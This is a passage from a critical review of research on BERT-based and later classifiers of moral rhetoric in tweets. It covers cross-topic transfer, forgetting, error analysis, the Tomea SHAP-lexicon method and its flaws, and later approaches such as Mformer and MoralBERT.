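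The amount of forgetting depended on the new topic. Further training on Black Lives Matter, which has a good mix of labels, lowered macro F1 by 0.07, while further training on hate speech lowered it by 0.25. In a more extreme case from the single-topic tests, a classifier trained on #MeToo fell from a macro F1 of 0.559 on that topic to 0.051 after further training on hate speech, close to the 0.044 it would have scored by always answering "nonmoral".

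The classifiers mainly lost the ability to detect moral rhetoric. Moral tweets labelled as nonmoral made up 26% of their errors on the source topics before the further training and 39% afterwards.

Training on less of the new data reduces the forgetting but does not prevent it. With 10% of the target tweets, macro F1 on the source topics fell by about 0.07, roughly as much as it rose on the target. This drop does not matter if the classifier will be used only on the new topic, but it makes the method a poor choice for a single classifier meant to cover all seven.

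The simplest way to avoid it is to train on all the tweets together. This gave 0.533 on the target topic, nearly as good as the finetune scenario, and 0.662 on the source topics, with no loss. Liscio and colleagues call this the ideal scenario because it needs all the data at once. It also takes longer, since training time grows with the number of tweets and each new topic requires retraining from the start. But the corpus is public and BERT is small by current standards, so mixing the tweets seems the better choice for most researchers who work with them.

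### A high score on the hate-speech topic

A classifier trained and tested on the hate-speech tweets had a micro F1 of 0.922, the highest of any topic, but a macro F1 of 0.090. Labelling every tweet nonmoral gives nearly the same scores, so training achieved almost nothing. Giving every tweet all eleven labels would produce a slightly higher macro F1, about 0.10.

The topic has 4,873 tweets, of which 4,509 are labelled nonmoral. Four are labelled fairness, five purity, seven subversion and nine care. In ten-fold cross-validation, each tenth of the tweets serves once as the test set, so some test sets contain no examples of these labels and can't measure whether a classifier has learned them. Training on the other six topics didn't help either, as that classifier had a macro F1 of 0.087 here. Hoover and colleagues had similar trouble with a kind of neural network older than BERT. Trained only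 to tell moral tweets from nonmoral ones, it had an F1 of 0.14 on this topic and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the others.

Hate speech can be the least moral topic because the labels concern moral rhetoric. A tweet can be immoral and full of slurs without appealing to any moral concern.

How the annotators' answers were combined also contributed. The adjusted agreement on "nonmoral" in this topic was only 0.34, which means that two annotators gave the same answer about 67% of the time. Nearly every tweet had three annotators, and when three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so an average of 67% implies that the annotators split on whether about half of the tweets were nonmoral. By this estimate, some 2,000 of the 4,509 "nonmoral" tweets had at least one annotator who disagreed with that label. The classifier's micro F1 of 0.922 counts these doubtful labels as fully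 correct when the classifier reproduces them.

### Four types of error

Liscio and colleagues sorted the classifiers' errors into four types. A classifier can label a moral tweet nonmoral, give a nonmoral tweet a moral value, choose a value from the wrong foundation, or choose the opposite pole of the right foundation, such as harm instead of care. The table shows each type's share of the errors and the percentage for which no annotator had chosen the classifier's answer.

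| Trained on | Tested on | Missed moral tweet | False moral value | Wrong foundation | Opposite pole | No annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six topics | Same six | 25.8 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 3.5 | 26.1 |
| Six topics | New topic | 34.7 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 2.8 | 40.2 |
| One topic | Six new topics | 41.8 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 1.8 | 49.5 |

Classifiers missed moral tweets more often when the topic was new, especially if they had been trained on only one topic. A new topic will therefore look less moralised than it is. A social scientist who compares it with a topic from the training data could then find a difference in moral language that comes entirely from the classifier.

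Liscio and colleagues conclude from the small number of opposite-pole errors that the classifiers generally learn not to confuse virtues with vices, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Any moral tweet has nine wrong values, and only one is the opposite pole. If a classifier chose among the nine at random, about 11% of its wrong values would be opposites. Within the source topics, the figure is 9% (3.5 out of 39.8). The labels are not equally common, so 11% is only a rough benchmark, but a classifier that had learned to tell virtues from vices should be further below it.

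### Are most of the errors mild?

According to Liscio and colleagues, most of the errors are not severe, because at least one annotator agreed with the classifier. This was true of 74% of errors within the source topics, 60% when a classifier moved from six topics to a new one, and just over 50% when it moved from one topic to six.

It is reasonable to be more forgiving of a classifier's error when a human reader also made it, though on some tweets it is easy to match one annotator. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, give the example of a tweet reporting that Freddie Gray needed spinal surgery after police beat him, and that he died. Harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral each got two annotators' votes, and authority and subversion got one each. Annotators chose six of the eleven possible labels, so a program that picked one label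 at random would match at least one annotator more than half the time.

Judging the claim requires knowing how often at least one annotator would agree with an error by chance. Liscio and colleagues don't calculate this, but other figures for the corpus allow a rough estimate. Nguyen and colleagues, who merged virtues and vices, found that at least one annotator had chosen a given foundation for between 22% (purity) and 41% (care) of the tweets. The range falls to about 16% to 27% without the tweets that carry the label by majority vote, for which assigning it would not be an error. If a program assigned foundations at random, at least one annotator would therefore agree with about a fifth of its errors. The share would be lower if the program had to choose between virtue and vice, as the classifiers did.

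False "nonmoral" answers need separate treatment. "Nonmoral" is by far the most common label, so an annotator who disagreed with the majority on a moral tweet may well have chosen it. Many of the errors made by a program that labelled every tweet nonmoral would therefore count as mild.

The strictest way to allow for this is to assume that every false "nonmoral" answer had an annotator's support. Within the source topics, 74% of all errors had such support and 26% were false "nonmoral" answers. At least 48% of all errors were then wrongly assigned values with support, which is 65% of all wrongly assigned values. The same calculation gives at least 38% for the move from six topics to a new one, and at least 15% for the move from one topic to six.

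The claim therefore holds up well for familiar topics, where 65% is far above chance. It probably also holds for a new topic after training on six others. For classifiers trained on a single topic, support for their wrong values could still have been no better than chance. The true share is probably higher than 15%, though, because some false "nonmoral" answers will have had no support.

Even these comparisons may make the classifiers look better than they are. Errors are probably more common on tweets that divided the annotators, and a random label would also match an annotator's choice more often on those tweets. Alvarez Nogales and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, found that tweets with a strong moral meaning were harder to annotate, so the classifier's errors may look mildest on these tweets. A better test would give each misclassified tweet a random wrong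 label and count how often an annotator had chosen it.

If disagreement among annotators excuses errors, it should also reduce the credit for correct answers. Within the source topics, only 38% of the correct predictions matched every annotator's answer. For another 17%, between half and two-thirds of the annotators agreed with the prediction.

### How far the results apply to other models

These results are for BERT as researchers used it in 2022, on English tweets about American topics. Liscio and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler models, an LSTM (an older neural network that reads text word by word) and fastText, which learns from fragments of words. When trained on six topics and tested on the seventh, the LSTM had an average macro F1 of 0.289, fastText 0.348 and BERT 0.451. All three did worse on the old topics after further training. BERT's advantage suggests that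 training on general language before training on the moral labels helps a classifier transfer to new topics, so newer models would probably do better still.

Classifiers also face harder moves than those Liscio and colleagues tested, which changed the topic but kept the platform, the labelling scheme and the method of selecting tweets. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) reports that micro F1 fell by 14.9% when classifiers trained on Twitter moved to Reddit, but by only 1.5% in the other direction. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) used DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, and counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. On the tweets in this corpus, DeBERTa's F1 for fairness was 0.78 after training on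 other tweets and 0.63 after training on Reddit comments. For loyalty, the scores were 0.70 and 0.54. Later methods transfer better, including a detector in *Less Is Moral* (2026) that beat Mformer on five unfamiliar datasets.

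## What the Twitter classifiers learned: comparing influential words across topics

A transfer score shows how well a classifier does on a topic, but not which words it relies on there. In *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023), Enrico Liscio, Oscar Araque and colleagues compared these words across the seven topics of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. Their method, Tomea (from the Greek for "domain"), lists the influential words for each label in each topic and measures how much the lists differ.

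The researchers trained seven BERT classifiers, one per topic. They trained each one first on tweets about the other six topics and then on 90% of the tweets about its own.

### Dividing a score among words

Tomea measures a word's influence with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the words of a text, and the payoff is the classifier's score for one label.

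Suppose a text consists of the two words "fraudulent election", and a classifier gives these scores for cheating when some of the words are missing:

| Words present | Score for cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| "fraudulent" | 0.55 |
| "election" | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.75 |

Adding "fraudulent" raises the score by 0.50 when the text is empty and by 0.65 when it already contains "election". The Shapley value of "fraudulent" is the average of the two, 0.575. For "election", the increases are 0.05 and 0.20, which average to 0.125. The two Shapley values add up to 0.70, the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty text.

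With more words, the Shapley value averages over every order in which one could add them. For a text of *k* words:

impact of word *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *k*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the words in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. In the two-word example it is always one half.

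Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive way of dividing the score meets all three of the following conditions. The impacts must add up to the score, an absent word must have no impact, and a word's impact must not fall if the model changes so that the word adds at least as much to the score as before, whichever other words are present.

Deleting one word at a time would be simpler, but it fails when several words are each enough to produce a high score. If a tweet contains both "fraud" and "liar", deleting either may barely change the score for cheating, so both would look unimportant. In a medical example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a model was 98.7% confident that a patient with an acute stroke needed immediate care. Deleting single words changed its confidence by less than 0.01, and filler words ranked highly. Methods that tried combinations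 of words ranked the three main stroke symptoms first.

Trying every combination takes a lot of computation, since a tweet of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a smaller number. They also have to replace the missing words, because most models can't process a text with gaps. Ideally, the program would average over replacements that fit the rest of the text. Lundberg and Lee's approximations may instead treat the words as independent of one another, even though words in a sentence depend on each other.

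### From word impacts to distances between topics

Tomea runs SHAP on every tweet about a topic, using that topic's classifier. It merges different forms of a word, such as "election" and "elections", and adds up the word's impacts on each label across all the tweets. The totals for a label form its lexicon for that topic. The researchers left out the label "nonmoral", so they had 70 lexicons, one for each of ten labels in each of seven topics.

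A word's total impact depends on how common the word is and how strongly it affects each tweet. A word with an impact of 0.05 in each of 200 tweets has a total of 10, twice that of a word with an impact of 0.50 in each of 10 tweets.

Tomea then standardises the word totals in each lexicon by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 20 means that a word's total is 20 standard deviations above the mean. Such extreme values are possible because a lexicon has thousands of words, most of which presumably have little effect on the label.

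To compare two topics on one label, Tomea takes the *n* words that appear in both lexicons. If a word has the standardised impact *a* in one topic and *b* in the other, the m-distance (short for "moral element distance") is:

m-distance = √( Σ (*a* − *b*)² ) ÷ *n*

The d-distance (domain distance) combines the ten m-distances for a pair of topics:

d-distance = √( m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀² )

The table shows the m-distances between All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, all multiplied by 100 to make them easier to read.

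| Foundation | Distance for the virtue | Distance for the vice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority/subversion | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Care/harm | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| Loyalty/betrayal | 1.54 | 1.34 |
| Fairness/cheating | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| Purity/degradation | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Their squares add up to 21.59, and the square root is 4.65. The published d-distance is 4.64, and rounding explains the difference.

The d-distances range from 4.62 to 6.84. As the researchers expected, All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter are relatively close. But the closest pair is the presidential election and Hurricane Sandy, which have little obvious in common. The Baltimore protests and hate speech are the farthest from the other topics overall. The researchers attribute this to the small number of moral tweets in both, which makes their lexicons poor.

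These differences are hard to interpret. The researchers point out that even two collections of tweets on the same topic would probably have a distance above zero, but they don't estimate it. They could have split one topic in half, or trained the same classifier twice from different random starting points, and measured the distance between the results. If that distance were around 4, the gap between 4.64 and 5.38, for example, would be much less informative.

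Another problem is that dividing by *n* makes the distance shrink as the shared vocabulary grows. If the shared words differ by the same typical amount, the square root of the sum of squares grows only in proportion to √*n*. With a typical difference of 1, the m-distance (after multiplying by 100) is 3.16 for two topics that share 1,000 words and 1.58 for two that share 4,000. The researchers intended this, to reward topics with more words in common. But it means that a small distance can come from a large shared vocabulary, even if the classifiers use those words quite differently. Dividing by √*n* would have avoided this.

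The problem does not affect comparisons between labels for the same two topics, because *n* is the same for each label. All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter are closer on purity than on subversion by this measure, regardless of the size of their shared vocabulary.

### "Treason", "brotherhood" and the two kinds of subversion

The lexicons themselves are easier to interpret than the distances. Here are some of the standardised impacts that the researchers report:

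| Word | Label | Impact in one topic | Impact in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | Fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| fraudulent | Cheating | 22.6 (All Lives Matter) | 16.0 (Black Lives Matter) |
| treason | Betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| brotherhood | Purity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
| embarrassing | Degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

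"Equality" and "fraudulent" are sensible cues in both topics. "Protect" and "compassion" are influential words for care in both All Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy tweets, while "rescue" and "donation" are specific to the hurricane. These examples fit the earlier finding that only part of what a classifier learns about moral rhetoric carries over to other topics.

"Treason" is harder to explain. The word may affect the Black Lives Matter classifier more strongly, or it may appear more often in Black Lives Matter tweets. The All Lives Matter classifier had already trained on those tweets, so it could have learned the association. Tomea changes both the classifier and the tweets, so we can't tell from the totals which made the difference. We could find out by running both classifiers on the same tweets.

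A single word like this can also greatly affect the distance. The two values for "treason" differ by 22, which adds 484 to the sum of squares for betrayal. If the topics share 4,000 words, the whole sum is about 2,870, so "treason" accounts for about a sixth of it.

"Brotherhood" is a strong cue for purity in All Lives Matter, although it seems to belong under loyalty. Only 81 tweets in that topic carry the purity label, so a few that happen to contain the word could have produced the association. The researchers suggest that embarrassment is relevant to degradation in the Baltimore protests but not in hurricane relief. They may be right, but only 28 of the Baltimore tweets carry the degradation label, so a few tweets could also have produced the association between "embarrassing" and degradation.

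The influential words for subversion include "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio, Araque and colleagues conclude in *Tomea*, their slides on the method, that people frown upon subversion in All Lives Matter and encourage it in Black Lives Matter.

This is plausible, given what the two movements stand for, but the lexicons are weak evidence for it. They list words that raise the score for subversion, but don't show whether the writer approves of it. "Encourage" could come from tweets that accuse someone of encouraging riots. The quoted tweets don't settle the matter either. In the All Lives Matter tweet with "mayhem", the writer condemns violence and pillage but supports civil disobedience, which is itself a form of subversion. In the Black Lives Matter tweet, the writer objects to people who confuse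 defiance with racist terrorism. Testing the interpretation would require reading a sample of subversion tweets from each topic and counting how many of the writers approve of subversion.

The researchers say that they picked the examples to illustrate the method, that a few examples may not be significant, and that other data could change them.

### What the crowd study tested

The researchers also asked people to compare the lexicons. Each question showed the ten words with the highest impact for one label in each of three topics, A, B and C, in bubbles sized by impact. Participants rated on a six-point scale whether A's words were more similar to B's or to C's. With seven topics and ten labels, there were 1,050 comparisons, and three people answered each. The researchers kept the answers of the 159 participants, out of 186, who passed control questions in which A and B were identical.

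They then compared the average answer with Tomea's, which is the m-distance between A and B minus the m-distance between A and C. The mean rank correlation was 0.4. It varied little between topics (0.31 to 0.50) but a lot between labels:

| Label | Correlation | Label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.74 | Degradation | 0.35 |
| Betrayal | 0.63 | Care | 0.34 |
| Harm | 0.57 | Cheating | 0.23 |
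| Loyalty | 0.52 | Authority | 0.20 |
| Subversion | 0.51 | Purity | −0.05 |

A shortage of labelled tweets explains little of this variation, since the number of tweets with a label correlated only weakly with the agreement (0.24). The researchers suggest that some labels are harder to recognise in text, or that the topics differ too little on them for people to notice. Participants also disagreed with one another somewhat (their answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect consistency), which limits how well any measure could match their answers.

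A correlation of 0.4 is reasonable given that people saw ten words and the m-distance uses thousands. But the participants only judged whether two lists looked alike, without reading the tweets, so their answers can't show whether the lists accurately reflected what the classifier had learned or whether it classified the tweets correctly.

People and Tomea can both rate a lexicon as clearly different from the others even if it is a poor one, as the hate-speech topic shows. The topic's classifier had a macro F1 of only 0.087 on tweets it wasn't trained on, and only four of the topic's tweets carry the fairness label, so its fairness lexicon is very unlikely to be a good account of how people talk about fairness. Yet hate speech had the highest correlation of any topic, at 0.50, and the correlation for fairness within it was 0.80.

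### Does a small distance predict good transfer?

To test the d-distance, the researchers checked whether classifiers do better on topics closer to their own. They ran each classifier on the other six topics, which gave 42 macro F1 scores. These scores had a correlation of −0.79 with the d-distances, meaning that classifiers tended to do better on closer topics. The researchers conclude that Tomea can give useful insight into out-of-domain performance.

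However, according to an appendix to the paper, each classifier trained on the other six topics before it trained on its own, so these topics were not new to it. The "out-of-domain" scores therefore seem to measure how much a classifier retained from its earlier training. The first column of scores in the table comes from the 2022 experiment by Liscio and colleagues, in which the classifier's training included no tweets about the topic. The other scores come from the Tomea study.

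| Topic | Topic never in training (2022) | Topic last in training | Best score with another topic last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 0.579 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| Baltimore protests | 0.292 | 0.321 | 0.562 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.753 | 0.853 | 0.880 |
| Hate speech | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.128 |
| Election | 0.548 | 0.648 | 0.755 |
| #MeToo | 0.513 | 0.623 | 0.677 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 0.386 | 0.539 | 0.723 |

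On every topic, the best "out-of-domain" classifier beat the one that had finished its training on that topic. For instance, the classifier that finished on #MeToo scored 0.723 on Hurricane Sandy, compared with 0.539 for the Hurricane Sandy classifier. The out-of-domain test was probably easier, since #MeToo tweets are unlikely to prepare a classifier for hurricane tweets better than other hurricane tweets do. The appendix mentions keeping tweets out of training only for a classifier's final topic, so the classifiers had probably trained on the same tweets that the researchers used to test them on the other six.

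The average of the 42 scores is 0.556. In 2022, Liscio and colleagues trained classifiers in the same order, tested them on the earlier topics, and used the average score, 0.549, as a measure of catastrophic forgetting. The correlation of −0.79 probably also reflects forgetting, in that a classifier forgets less about an earlier topic if its final topic is similar. We can't infer from it how well the classifier would do on a topic it had never trained on.

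Much of the correlation also comes from two topics. When the researchers calculate the correlation separately for each classifier, using its six scores, it is between −0.54 and −1.0 for five of them. It is positive for the Baltimore protests (0.43) and hate speech (0.31), so those two classifiers tended to do better on more distant topics. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of moral tweets in both. Both topics are also far from most of the others and have low scores, which strengthens the overall correlation. Without them, the correlation across the remaining 20 scores is only −0.31.

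Some topics are also easier than others for every classifier. The other six classifiers all scored highest on Black Lives Matter and lowest on hate speech. We can remove this effect by taking one test topic at a time and checking whether the classifiers with closer final topics did better on it. The correlation between distance and score, calculated from the published scores, is between −0.77 and −0.94 for five of the test topics, −0.49 for Black Lives Matter and close to zero for hate speech. So distance does seem to be related to forgetting. But here too the Baltimore and hate-speech classifiers strongly affect the correlations, because they did worst on most topics. Without them, the order is almost reversed for Black Lives Matter, where the classifier that finished on Hurricane Sandy did best even though its final topic is the farthest of the remaining four.

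Even if the d-distance predicted transfer to new topics, it would not help a researcher who has only unlabelled tweets on a new topic, because Tomea needs a classifier trained on each topic and therefore labels for both. Tomea is more useful for someone who has labelled some tweets and wants to know what changed after further training on them, as the researchers themselves suggest. They warn that a higher score on a new topic may hide serious mistakes, especially if the topic concerns a minority group, and a list of influential words could help someone find such mistakes.

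The researchers tested Tomea only on English tweets about American topics, and they don't know how well it would work on longer texts, in languages with more complex word forms, or with models that had less text to learn from. Most of the crowd participants lived in Europe, and they did not need to know anything about the topics. The researchers also warn that governments could misuse the method against minorities.

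### Association and understanding

A word's impact shows that the classifier's score depends on the word. It doesn't show that the classifier has learned the moral concept, and it can even hide the difference between a classifier that handles language well and one that doesn't. Consider the text "not obey" and two imaginary classifiers for authority:

| Words present | First classifier | Second classifier |
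|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "obey" | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first classifier, "not" has no effect alone but cancels most of the effect of "obey", roughly as negation should. The second adds 0.30 for "obey" and subtracts 0.20 for "not" wherever they appear, like a weighted dictionary. Both classifiers give Shapley values of 0.30 for "obey" and −0.20 for "not", so no one could tell them apart from these values alone. BERT's advantage over dictionaries may well come partly from such combinations of words, which a lexicon of single words leaves out.

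The researchers recognise that single words are a crude form of explanation, and suggest improving Tomea with explanations based on rules.

### How faithful are the explanations?

SHAP may also identify the wrong words. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) explains the usual distinction between a plausible explanation, which seems reasonable to a human reader, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. "Equality" is a plausible cue for fairness, and researchers can test whether it is a faithful one by removing the word from the tweets and seeing how far the score falls.

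*Less Is Moral* reports both kinds of test for a moral classifier built on the language model Llama 3.1. The classifier picks out words as evidence for its labels, and its developers trained one version on passages that people had marked as the reason for a label. This version's evidence words matched those people had marked fairly well, with an F1 of 0.63, and removing them lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label by 0.25 on average. Without this training, the match fell to 0.12 and the drop in confidence to 0.04. Yet both versions identified the five foundations in the same collection of tweets about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.57. So accurate labels don't guarantee that a system's labels depend on the words it presents as evidence. These evidence words did not come from SHAP, however, so the result doesn't show that Tomea's lexicons are wrong.

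SHAP has had mixed results in tests. In its favour, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that two methods based on Shapley values clearly beat deleting single words on all three measures of faithfulness it used.

However, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found that a version of SHAP and five other explanation methods systematically favored some positions in a sequence even when the model had nothing to learn. They took the version of BERT used by the Tomea researchers and trained it on meaningless sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so no position should have seemed more important than another. SHAP's preferences were moderate, at 0.19 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1, compared with 0.39 to 0.53 for the worst method. The usual tests of faithfulness did not detect the problem, since removing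 words makes little difference to a model that has learned nothing.

This matters most for the hate-speech classifier, and to a lesser extent for the Baltimore one. Both had learned so little about the moral labels in their own topics that their lexicons may partly reflect the biases of SHAP. This is less of a concern for classifiers that work well. When Kamp and colleagues trained BERT to recognise statements about causes, it did so almost perfectly and the biases were mostly smaller, though its explanations still favoured the last sentence.

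*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection to every method that removes words, arguing that explanations made this way are valid only if the model's training included texts with similar gaps. Tomea's classifiers were trained on complete tweets, so their scores for fragments may be erratic, and a Shapley value is an average over such scores. BERT learned to fill in missing words before fine-tuning, which may reduce the problem. But only a few words were missing at a time, and many of the combinations of words in a Shapley value leave out most of the text.

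Adding up impacts over many texts may introduce its own errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) produced an overall SHAP ranking of 116 features inside a language model and compared it with the effects of changing each feature directly. SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features had large effects, with a correlation of 0.26, but no better than chance at identifying whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. The result may not carry over to Tomea, because features inside a model are not words, but Tomea's lexicons depend on both the size and the direction of summed impacts.

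The Tomea researchers could check their lexicons in a similar way, by replacing "treason" with a neutral word in tweets about betrayal and comparing how far each classifier's score falls. The crowd study and the correlation with F1 scores can't replace this test, because neither measures how changing a word affects the classifier.

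## Detecting moral foundations on new sources: from combined datasets to large language models

Classifiers trained on some Twitter topics do worse on a new one, and labelling even 500 new tweets takes a lot of reading. Researchers have therefore tried to detect moral foundations in unfamiliar texts with few or no new labels. They have changed how BERT learns from existing datasets, combined more of those datasets, and used large language models to label texts without training them for the task.

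### Giving more weight to tweets that resemble the target

Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, used the same seven Twitter topics as Liscio and colleagues. They proposed that when the target is Hurricane Sandy, for example, an election tweet that reads like a hurricane tweet should count for more in training than one that doesn't.

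They attach two small networks to BERT. The weighting network learns to estimate the probability *w* that a tweet comes from the target topic. The prediction network learns to predict moral labels from tweets on the other six topics, with the penalty for each tweet multiplied by its *w*. A mistake on a tweet with a *w* of 0.6 therefore counts six times as much as the same mistake on one with a *w* of 0.1.

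The weighting needs tweets from the target topic but no moral labels for them. However, Huang and colleagues used a fifth of the target's labelled tweets to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the method as they tested it needs some labels.

Weighting helped slightly on all seven topics. Compared with BERT trained on the same six topics without weights, it raised F1 by 0.018 on average and by at most 0.036, on Black Lives Matter. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 12.1%, is for the election topic and compares the average of two weighted networks (BERT and an older type) with the average of four baselines, two of which were trained only on election tweets. For BERT alone, weighting raised F1 on this topic from 0.735 to 0.758, or about 3%.

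The justification for the method is also weaker than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues assume that topics with similar language have similar moral values, but their own test found no significant relationship (a correlation of 0.165, with a p-value of 0.49). They also report a similarity of 0.021 between the moral labels of All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter. Their published label frequencies give a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so they may have reported distances as similarities. Weighting could still help by reducing the influence of tweets whose vocabulary never comes up in the target topic.

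### Merging datasets and hiding where texts came from

Merging datasets gives a classifier more examples, but it can also introduce misleading patterns. If most COVID-19 tweets in the training data are labeled care or harm, a model may learn to predict care for anything that looks like a pandemic tweet. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, tried to prevent this by removing the cues that show which dataset a text came from.

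Their system contains a second classifier that tries to identify a text's dataset from the numbers BERT produces for it. Training improves this classifier, but adjusts BERT in the opposite direction, so that the datasets become harder to tell apart. In simplified form, BERT's training minimises:

penalty for moral labels − λ × penalty for identifying the dataset + penalty for straying from BERT's original output

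λ controls how strongly training pushes BERT to remove cues to a text's origin. The last term keeps BERT from losing useful information along with those cues. Guo and colleagues also increase the penalty for missing rare labels. If a tenth of the texts carry a label, they multiply the penalty for missing it by nine.

They used four datasets: 18,991 tweets from the Twitter corpus, 2,430 tweets about COVID-19, 1,849 tweets by members of the US Congress, and 35,985 passages from the news articles used to build the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. The table shows F1 scores, weighted by label frequency, for models trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth.

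| Test dataset | Embedding similarity (no training) | BERT | BERT with origin hidden | Full method, with rare labels weighted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Congress tweets | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| News passages | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The full method beat plain BERT in all 28 combinations of training and test data that Guo and colleagues tried. But only about a quarter of the improvement in the table comes from hiding the origin of texts. The rest comes from the heavier penalty for missing rare labels, which makes a model assign labels more often, much as a lower threshold would.

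The full method can assign a label too freely. After training on COVID-19 tweets, it found 97% of the tweets about authority in a sample of 370 Congress tweets, but only 12% of the tweets it labelled authority were about authority, compared with 10% if it had given every tweet that label. Across all ten labels, the full method scored about 0.33 on this sample, while giving every tweet every label would score about 0.28. Plain BERT scored only 0.10 after the same training, well below that baseline, so its threshold for assigning labels was probably far too strict. Tuning the threshold would have made the comparison fairer.

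The method also trains on unlabelled texts from the target dataset, which plain BERT was not trained on. This suits researchers who have already collected their texts, but they have to retrain the model for each new collection.

### The Reddit corpus, Mformer and MoralBERT

By 2022 researchers also had the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, with 17,886 comments from 12 forums about US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Its annotators labelled equality and proportionality separately and used "thin morality" for comments that express moral concern without a clear foundation. They did not distinguish virtues from vices.

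Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer on this corpus together with the Twitter corpus and the news articles. To make the labels match, they merged equality and proportionality into fairness and counted text labelled as thin morality as expressing no foundation. Mformer consists of five copies of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, each fine-tuned to detect one foundation. A single model with five outputs had an AUC 11% to 19% lower.

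Mformer did best on tweets, with an AUC of 0.91 for authority, and worst on news sentences, where it scored between 0.71 and 0.75. The news labels are probably part of the reason, because Nguyen and colleagues gave a sentence a label if any part of it was in a passage that readers had highlighted.

They also tested Mformer on four collections it had not trained on:

| Collection | Texts | AUC, from the worst to the best foundation |
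|---|---|---|
| Vignettes, each describing a violation of one foundation | 115 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Arguments from online debates | 320 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Rules of thumb about everyday behaviour | 29,000 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Rules of thumb behind chatbots' answers | 11,000 | 0.65–0.75 |

On the vignettes, Mformer did worst on loyalty, partly because it confused loyalty with authority, as in a vignette about a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team. The lower scores on the rules of thumb may be due more to the test labels. For instance, a rule that people should temper honesty with compassion is not labeled "care", so Mformer's high care score for it counts as a mistake.

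Nguyen and colleagues applied Mformer to 2,135 disputed posts on r/AmItheAsshole and 466,485 readers' judgments of them. In one post, a man had invited his atheist friends to his wedding party but not to the Catholic ceremony. Readers who cleared him were more likely to appeal to care (the odds were 1.6 times as high), and those who blamed him were more likely to appeal to fairness (2.5 times as high). A judgment counted as appealing to a foundation if its score for that foundation was in the top 20%. This rule avoids having to choose a score threshold for an unfamiliar kind of text, but it also fixes how common each foundation is. The results can therefore show which side appealed to fairness more, but not how often people appealed to it overall.

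MoralBERT, by Preniqi and colleagues, distinguishes virtues from vices, with a separate BERT model for each. Its training data came from 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. Because the Reddit labels don't distinguish virtues from vices, Preniqi and colleagues used VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is, to choose between them. But a text can express a virtue in mostly negative words. For example, "I cried for those poor abandoned kids and took them in" describes care. Some of MoralBERT's training labels are therefore probably wrong.

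To see how well MoralBERT handles a new platform, it was trained on two platforms and tested on a third. A version that hid the origin of texts, following Guo and colleagues, did better than the ordinary version, but only about as well as GPT-4, which had seen no labelled examples.

### Asking a language model for the labels

A researcher can use a large language model as a detector by naming the foundations in a prompt and asking which of them a text expresses. Luana Bulla and colleagues concluded in an early comparison, *Large Language Models meet moral values* (2025), that language models were better at this than human annotators. According to Skórski and Landowska, the comparison used a single dataset and left out the texts on which annotators disagreed, which are the hardest.

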